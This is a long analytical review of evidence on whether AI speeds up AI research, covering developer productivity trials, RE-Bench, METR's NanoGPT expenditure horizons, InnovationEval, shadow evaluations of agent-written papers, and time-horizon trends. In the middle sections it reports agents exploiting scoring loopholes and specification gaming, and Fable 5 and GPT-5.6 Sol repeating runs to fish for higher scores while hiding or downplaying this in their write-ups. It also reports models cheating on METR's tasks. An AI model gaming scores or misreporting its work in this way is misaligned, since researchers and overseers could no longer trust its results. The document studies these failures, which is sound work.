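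Some developers now started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. METR considers this and several other problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks. Another of these lesser problems is that some people were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. Such differences could make the time comparison misleading in either direction.

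METR thinks developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. It also concludes that the trial probably understates the effect of AI, which seems right. If developers held back the tasks on which they expected the biggest savings, the true average was probably higher than the measured one. This argument depends partly on developers knowing where AI helps them, and the first trial showed that they can be badly wrong about that. But the same trial also showed that they could roughly tell which tasks AI helped with more, which is enough for the argument.

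*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's published data and found that AI cut task time by 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

TFD then made a rough guess at the effect of the missing data. If half of all developers and tasks were missing, and these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD gave no margins of error for this estimate and deliberately leaned towards high numbers. For example, it chose the one-hour cutoff partly because that produced a larger difference between tasks.

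Even so, 20% isn't an upper limit, because the tasks that developers held back may be unlike any they submitted. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it would be a time saving of 90%, far more than the 12% for the best group of tasks in the data. On the other hand, the surveys found that 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks, so the share of all tasks that were missing could be smaller than that. We can't tell from the data how these two points balance out.

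### Better trials, and what has replaced them

METR has proposed several ways around these problems, including shorter trials with higher pay, which would make working without AI less of a sacrifice. It has also proposed giving everyone the same task, as the Copilot and Google trials did. Developers then couldn't hold back work that suits AI, but the task might again be unlike real work.

METR could also assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. People would have less reason to hold back individual tasks, since they would know which condition they were in. But half the participants would have to give up AI entirely, so even more people might refuse to join. The results would also be noisier, because such a trial compares different people rather than tasks done by the same person.

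As AI becomes a normal part of work, trials face other problems besides refusals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists some, such as people in the control group secretly using AI and models being updated halfway through a trial. Secret use was rare in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues found three cases in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, and at least one was apparently accidental. People who no longer like to work without AI would be more tempted to use it secretly.

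Some newer research follows companies as they adopt AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses internal records from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged into its code. A study like this can cover a whole company for two years, including the effects of AI on colleagues who review the code. But it has no randomly chosen comparison group, and in this case the company had asked engineers to raise the same number it was counting. Several new models also came out during the period, and the records don't show who switched to them or when.

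Such studies can't replace a trial for measuring how much faster AI makes people. In August 2026, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, still listed METR's 2025 trial as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covered. That trial's result is badly out of date for current tools, but it remains the most careful test of experienced developers doing their own work.

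### What carries over to AI researchers

Open-source maintainers write code that has to fit a project many people will use for years, while a researcher at an AI company may write a script for a single experiment and then throw it away. AI would probably help more with the script, where untidy code matters less. Other code at AI companies is probably closer to what METR studied, such as the shared systems that run large training jobs, where a hidden mistake could waste a lot of computing power.

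Staff at AI companies can also use models that outsiders don't have yet, and they may be more practised at using AI. METR's follow-up covers late 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of models released since. Both differences suggest that gains inside AI companies are now larger than those in the trials, but we can't estimate how much larger from the trials.

Taken at face value, the follow-up would imply very little acceleration. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI saves them 18% of their time on each coding task, as it did for the returning developers. Their researcher uplift would be 1.1x by the square-root rule, and the research acceleration would be about 1.05x by Greenblatt's rule. Even a saving of 38%, the favourable end of the interval, would give a research acceleration of about 1.14x.

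Under Greenblatt's rule, a 3.5x uplift doubles the pace of research. AI that helped only with coding would have to make coding about 12 times faster to reach that uplift. None of the trials found a speedup close to 12x. But METR's design would be poor at detecting one, because developers would be especially unwilling to do a task by hand if AI could finish it in a twelfth of the time.

A fixed-task trial inside an AI company could detect such a large effect with very few people. If completion times varied as much as they did among Google's engineers, five people with AI and five without would be enough to tell a tenfold speedup from none. The task would have to be one that the company's researchers normally do, and the company would have to persuade five of them to work without AI for a few days. That is little effort for a check on claims of very large gains, though it would only check them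 for coding.

The trials are even weaker evidence about whether AI could do research alone. METR's tasks excluded code review and design discussions, and they didn't require anyone to choose a research question. A slowdown also doesn't mean that AI is far from working independently. Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the trial, could often write the core of a solution without help, though they usually left out things like documentation and important tests. Measuring how much AI can do by itself requires giving it the whole task.

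## AI agents compared with human experts on research tasks

AI agents working alone have beaten human experts at some research tasks since 2024, but in late 2026 they still fail badly at others. They do best when the goal is a number a computer can check quickly, such as a program's running time, and much worse when they have to invent a method or work out what evidence would answer a question. AI research involves both kinds of work, and nobody outside AI companies seems to know in what proportion.

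### RE-Bench

METR published an early direct comparison of AI agents and human experts in November 2024. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of seven research engineering problems. Agents and experts got the same starting code and the same number of hours, and a program scored their solutions. One problem was to speed up a small program for a graphics chip. Another was to use small experiments to predict which settings would work best for a larger training run.

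The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. For the 32-hour comparison, METR pooled several separate attempts and counted the best one, for both experts and agents, so nobody worked for 32 hours at a stretch.

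Agents led at two hours because they could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. Their fourfold lead was less impressive than it sounds, since the experts were still learning the code and had made little progress by then. With more time, the experts kept finding improvements after the agents had stopped finding any.

METR (2026) explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the high ones, so running it for twice as long doesn't yield twice as many apples. People pick more slowly but can reach more of the tree. If this is right, agents will look better than they are in a short contest, even when they can't make most of the improvements that people can.

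### Larger wins on scored tasks

The agents in RE-Bench used models from 2024, but Anthropic repeats a similar test with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

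The task stayed the same, so the results are good evidence that the models improved a lot in a year. We can't tell from them how far ahead of people the models are, because Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve with more than eight hours. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training.

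Companies often reduce results like these to a pass or fail in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. A model passes if it reaches the average score people reach in a set number of hours. METR cites the cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as examples, and notes that benchmarks with any human baseline often have one only at 8 or 40 hours. A pass at 40 hours means the model matched what people do in a full working week, but it doesn't show whether a person with two weeks would have done better, or how much the model's computing power cost.

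Agents had more freedom in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The project addressed an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. A group of Claude agents working in parallel reached 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power.

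The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is more than rewriting a program to run faster. But if the two researchers worked ordinary 40-hour weeks, the agents had ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so some of the 97% probably came from fitting the particular test. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the automatically scored tasks. That seems fairer, since the agents always had a number to improve.

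### The expenditure horizon

None of these tests fully accounts for cost. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that does. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the work resembles real AI research. For example, Muon, a training method invented for NanoGPT, is now widely used.

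METR first estimated what it costs for people to make progress. It asked two prolific contestants how long six of their improvements had taken, which came to about 14 hours for each 1% cut in training time. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind recent improvements. The model's estimates tended to be too low, and correcting for this gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

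METR then ran six agents, each based on a different model, from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including chip time. Training times vary by chance, so METR ran the agents' solutions again many times to see which gains were real. The expenditure horizon H is then the budget that satisfies this equation:

agent's gain in % after spending H = H / $2,500

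GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the longest. By the end of its run, Claude Opus 4.8 had cut the training time by about 1.5%, an improvement that would have cost around $3,750 in human labor.

These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human progress, which METR knows only roughly:

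| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The size of the gains is more reliable than the horizons. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cut the training time by 1% to 1.5%, about as much as one or two typical human contributions. People, with a little help from agents towards the end, had cut it by 57% since early 2025. METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to agents as of April.

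The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, probably because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and they used them wastefully. However, METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the final gains. The starting code also contained some improvements by other agents. If the apple-picking model is right, those agents had already made some of the easy improvements.

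Even the gains that survived METR's checks were not all useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and half for GPT-5.5. Some of the others worked only because they were fitted to the contest's exact target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. One exception, and the change the maintainer liked best, was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips.

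Gains of 1.5% are far smaller than Anthropic's 52x, even though both tests involve speeding up the training of a small model. The tests used different AI models, but the difference in starting code probably matters more. Early in the speedrun, contestants mostly added techniques that others had already published, and a 1% gain cost only about $200 of labor. An agent that knows the literature can quickly apply such techniques to code that lacks them. By March 2026, people had already done this for NanoGPT, and the remaining gains mostly required new ideas. AI companies' most important code is probably closer to this heavily optimized NanoGPT code.

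METR's six runs may not show the most that agents can do. Kirgis and colleagues mention a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect that reportedly beat its human baseline on the same contest. Newer models may also be less limited to small adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar contest in image recognition. Anthropic's Fable improved a solution that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Those two models went back to an older solution and improved it mostly by shortening its training. "Specification gaming" means meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose, a common problem on scored tasks.

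*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines how often AI agents' solutions to research tasks contain new approaches. It took the best of three solutions for each combination of model and task, 252 in all. Only three, or 1.2%, contained a new approach, and 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. Most of the others combined established techniques. New approaches were not concentrated among the strongest models, so a high score is a poor indicator of whether an agent had a new idea.

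### Rediscovering a human invention

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test directly for new ideas. An agent has to find a training technique as good as a human invention that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from one task. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

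Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had copied.

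Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. A research team using these agents would have to check every result, which would offset some of the time the agents saved.

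The agents had trouble not only coming up with an idea but also carrying it out well enough to get its full benefit. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also fell short of the original. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original even when it had the text of the paper.

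This is a single task, and it compares the agents with a successful human project. Most human projects don't produce anything as good as SDPO, and Owen and Bye don't compare the agents with researchers given the same 3,000 GPU-hours and instructions, so we can't tell how the agents rank against a typical researcher. Fable 5's result may also be too low because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The comparison is still evidence against full automation, which would require AI systems to make discoveries like SDPO at least as often as people do.

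### Papers graded by the people who knew the answer

InnovationEval specified what the agents should improve, but Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions with no score attached, in what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper on it. The original authors then grade the result as they would a submission to a top conference. Since their own paper isn't public, the agent can't have memorized it or find it online.

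Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer hold. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for chips.

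The authors rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Neither grader had much doubt. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow, and the conclusions stronger than the evidence supported.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Kirgis et al. had asked eleven colleagues for predictions, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

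The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the authors had first tried. But they tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on table data rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the authors called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

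Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to have other AI systems review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI may therefore be better at recognizing bad research than at doing good research. If so, companies could use AI reviewers to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

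Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, in case their own software had held the first agents back. Sol found more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and again made no original contribution.

There are good reasons not to trust the exact grades. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, as they acknowledge. But the papers were far from borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that others can check them.

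A more serious objection is that the original authors had months and far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the graders criticized the agents' judgment, not a lack of experiments. This reply is convincing for the Opus 4.8 runs but less so for Sol, which ran out of money with nearly 100 hours left, although managing a budget is also part of research.

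The standard was also high. Conferences like NeurIPS reject most papers by human researchers, and much of the useful work at AI companies would never make a conference paper. An agent could fail this test and still do much of a junior researcher's job.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment one step at a time. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, drawn from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It gave Claude models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did.

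Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 8 percentage points.

Anthropic selected moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than they do. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, in which the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time.

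To combine the two results roughly, suppose researchers go wrong at one decision in five and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The model's proposal would then be better at about 29% of decisions (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). For it to be better at half of them, researchers would have to go wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. The 29% is only an illustration, because real decisions don't divide neatly into good and bad, but the model is clearly still some way from being able to replace the researcher.

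It could still be useful as a second opinion, if the researcher can tell which of its suggestions are good. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months suggests models are getting better at this. A single next step is much easier to judge than a project. The agents in the shadow evaluations could make reasonable small decisions for days while the project as a whole made no progress.

### Why a score helps so much

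A training run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes, so an agent can test many ideas and find improvements even if most of its guesses are poor. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. People benefit less from fast feedback because they write and test code much more slowly. Agents lose much of this advantage when experiments are bigger. METR points out that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing power before it knows how well a new pretraining method works on frontier models. Researchers use small, cheap experiments as a guide, but someone must then judge whether the results will hold at full scale.

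Automatic scoring also makes a task easy to train on. A company can have a model attempt the task thousands of times and reinforce whatever raises the score. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on NanoGPT. If they do, METR's results overstate how well their models would do on an unfamiliar problem.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. METR found that when it started agents from an older NanoGPT record, the models already knew about later improvements. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished papers, and Epoch did so by choosing a paper too recent for the first two models to have seen. But memorization explains only part of the gap between scored and open-ended tasks, since Astra and Fable 5.1 probably knew about SDPO and still didn't match it.

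InnovationEval also shows that having a score to improve isn't enough for agents to improve a method. Its agents had clear numbers to raise, but their repeated runs raised them by chance without improving the method. The agents in Anthropic's safety project also had a score, and they did extremely well. Part of the reason may be that they only had to beat two people who had a week to work, whereas InnovationEval compared agents with a finished invention.

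An agent working on an open-ended question also has to decide when it has tested an idea fairly and when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't agree whether their agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment, or became locked into their first conclusions. The cause matters for forecasting, because better software for managing long projects might fix the last problem sooner than a lack of creativity.

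### What a win on a scored task leaves out

An agent that beats experts on a scored task can take over that kind of work, provided people have chosen a sensible goal and closed the loopholes in the scoring. Such work may make up much of AI research. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, and only rarely from brilliant insights. If so, agents could speed up AI research considerably even if they never become good at choosing problems.

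The evidence for this argument is mixed. Improving NanoGPT is among the most incremental kinds of research, yet METR's best agent improved it by only 1.5%. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that public discoveries of software security flaws have sped up sharply and those in mathematics somewhat, but that progress on optimization problems has not accelerated dramatically. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, so the public record isn't enough to answer the question.

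AI agents could also get better at scored tasks without improving as much at the rest of research, which would fit with Cunningham and colleagues' view that progress could come in spurts that stall. Even so, more efficient training is enough to ease a limit on compute, so drafters can't ignore agents' wins on scored tasks just because agents still write bad papers.

Beating people who have a few hours or a week doesn't show that agents could replace a research staff. METR's expenditure horizon suggests a better test. The horizon exists only because agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. An agent that kept finding improvements as cheaply as people at any budget would have no horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, AI would have automated the field by many definitions. Opus 4.8 was a long way from that on NanoGPT. In November 2026, Epoch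 AI also found that none of the six models it tested on its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee.

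## Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete

In early 2023, the best AI models could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours, and by November it was reportedly a full working week. METR measured these figures, called time horizons, on far more tasks than any contest between agents and experts has used, and many forecasts of automated AI research extrapolate from them. The rapid growth is well established for tasks that a computer can score, but horizons seem to be much shorter on real research work inside AI companies.

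### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The first version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples alone.

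Contractors with about five years of relevant experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used researchers' estimates for those.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts. If a task has a continuous score, the model must reach a level based on human performance to succeed. METR fits a curve to the results:

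chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any value of β.

Suppose an invented model makes 30 attempts at each of four task lengths:

| Task length | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 20 |
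| 2 hours | 10 |
| 4 hours | 6 |

A curve with β = 1 and h = 1 hour fits these results exactly. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, although none of the tasks takes an hour. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes new measurements.

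### The series since 2023

The table combines METR's own figures with values from METR's data reported in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A dash means none of these sources gives a value.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – | – |
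| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | about 4 hours |

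METR has revised these values more than once. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 3 hours. The new estimates generally fall within the old intervals (METR, 2026).

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to 12. The 80% horizons rose slightly, so the mistake had made the curves too flat.

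### How fast horizons double

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. They found that horizons doubled every 207 days (about seven months) between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. More recent estimates are around four months. Doubling every seven months means growth of 3.3x a year, compared with 8x for every four months and 17x for every 89 days.

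The estimated doubling times differ mainly because growth sped up, so a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months.

A short period also contains few models, so one uncertain value can change the estimated doubling time a lot. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.7 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, and 2.2 months if it were at the top. The March correction matters much less, because a 20% cut removes only about a third of one doubling.

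*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, very quickly while it is a small part of their computing budget, but not once it is a large part. There was still no clear sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing The Information.

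The growth doesn't seem to be a result of how METR timed people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and no variation changed the doubling times by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less robust, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, which METR ignores. A consistent error in the human times could also plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

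Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This pattern can't explain the fast growth since o1, which already had a horizon of 40 minutes, and if anything it makes that growth more impressive.

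### Why the measure has reached its limit

To place a model on its scale, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

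Long tasks are expensive to time. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. People also often fail at the tasks. In the first version, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than the very shortest ones. Timing a week-long task would require paying many skilled people for a week each, and most of them might fail.

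Cheating adds to the uncertainty in these estimates. Models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring, so METR has to check suspicious runs and decide how to count them. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The gap is wide because GPT-5.6 Sol was near the top of the scale, where the results of a few long tasks can move the whole curve.

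I trust the lower figure more, since a model that cheats hasn't done the work. But it may be too low, because it counts those runs as failures even though the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

METR published new measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

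This extends the scale, but the human times for the new tasks are again estimates. A horizon of a week is plausible on the earlier trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and doubling every four months would bring that to 40 hours, or one working week, by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. This agreement is only weak evidence for a one-week horizon, however, because the starting value of 12 hours is so uncertain.

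### 50% and 80% horizons

Few people would hand over important work to an assistant that fails half the time, so horizons at higher success rates also matter. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although both doubled about every seven months. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on β, the steepness of the curve relating success rate to task length.

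The choice of success rate can change how much progress a new model seems to make. Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2 at a 50% success rate, but only a 6% longer one at 80% (70 minutes against 66). The apparent leap in February 2026 therefore came almost entirely from long tasks that Opus 4.6 completed only some of the time. The 80% horizon then rose to 4 hours with Mythos Preview, if that figure is right.

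Companies may need a success rate far above 80% for work that nobody checks. Extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 95% gives a time horizon of about five minutes. This estimate is rough because METR doesn't think it can measure such high success rates well. METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model with a 50% success rate overall can still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency makes AI more useful than it would be if its failures were random, because people can learn which tasks to give it, but it also means that retrying a failed task often won't help.

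### From test tasks to AI research

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that such tasks are so unrealistic that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He points to differences from real work that METR itself lists: the tasks involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes have lasting consequences.

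Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. This is some evidence that the trend applies more widely, but it is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

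Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. AI research includes many kinds of work, so it has no single horizon.

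The best check is how AI does on the tasks researchers actually give it. OpenAI published such data in November 2026. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

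We applied METR's formula to these figures, assuming typical task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit is crude because it uses only two points for each date. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

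Still, the result doesn't fit Witkin's view that the trend is nearly meaningless. At a 50% success rate, horizons on real research tasks seem to have grown almost as fast as METR's. But they are far shorter than a working week, and horizons at 80% haven't grown, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised.

Ramez Naam emphasizes the 80% figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He concludes that AI is far less capable in the real world than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing.

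Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's contractors were new to the tasks, whereas a company's own staff know its code. When METR had both contractors and regular maintainers fix problems in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI performed as well as METR would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than it would expect from the maintainers' times. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their own staff would take, this difference could account for much of Naam's gap, though it wouldn't explain why the gap is growing.

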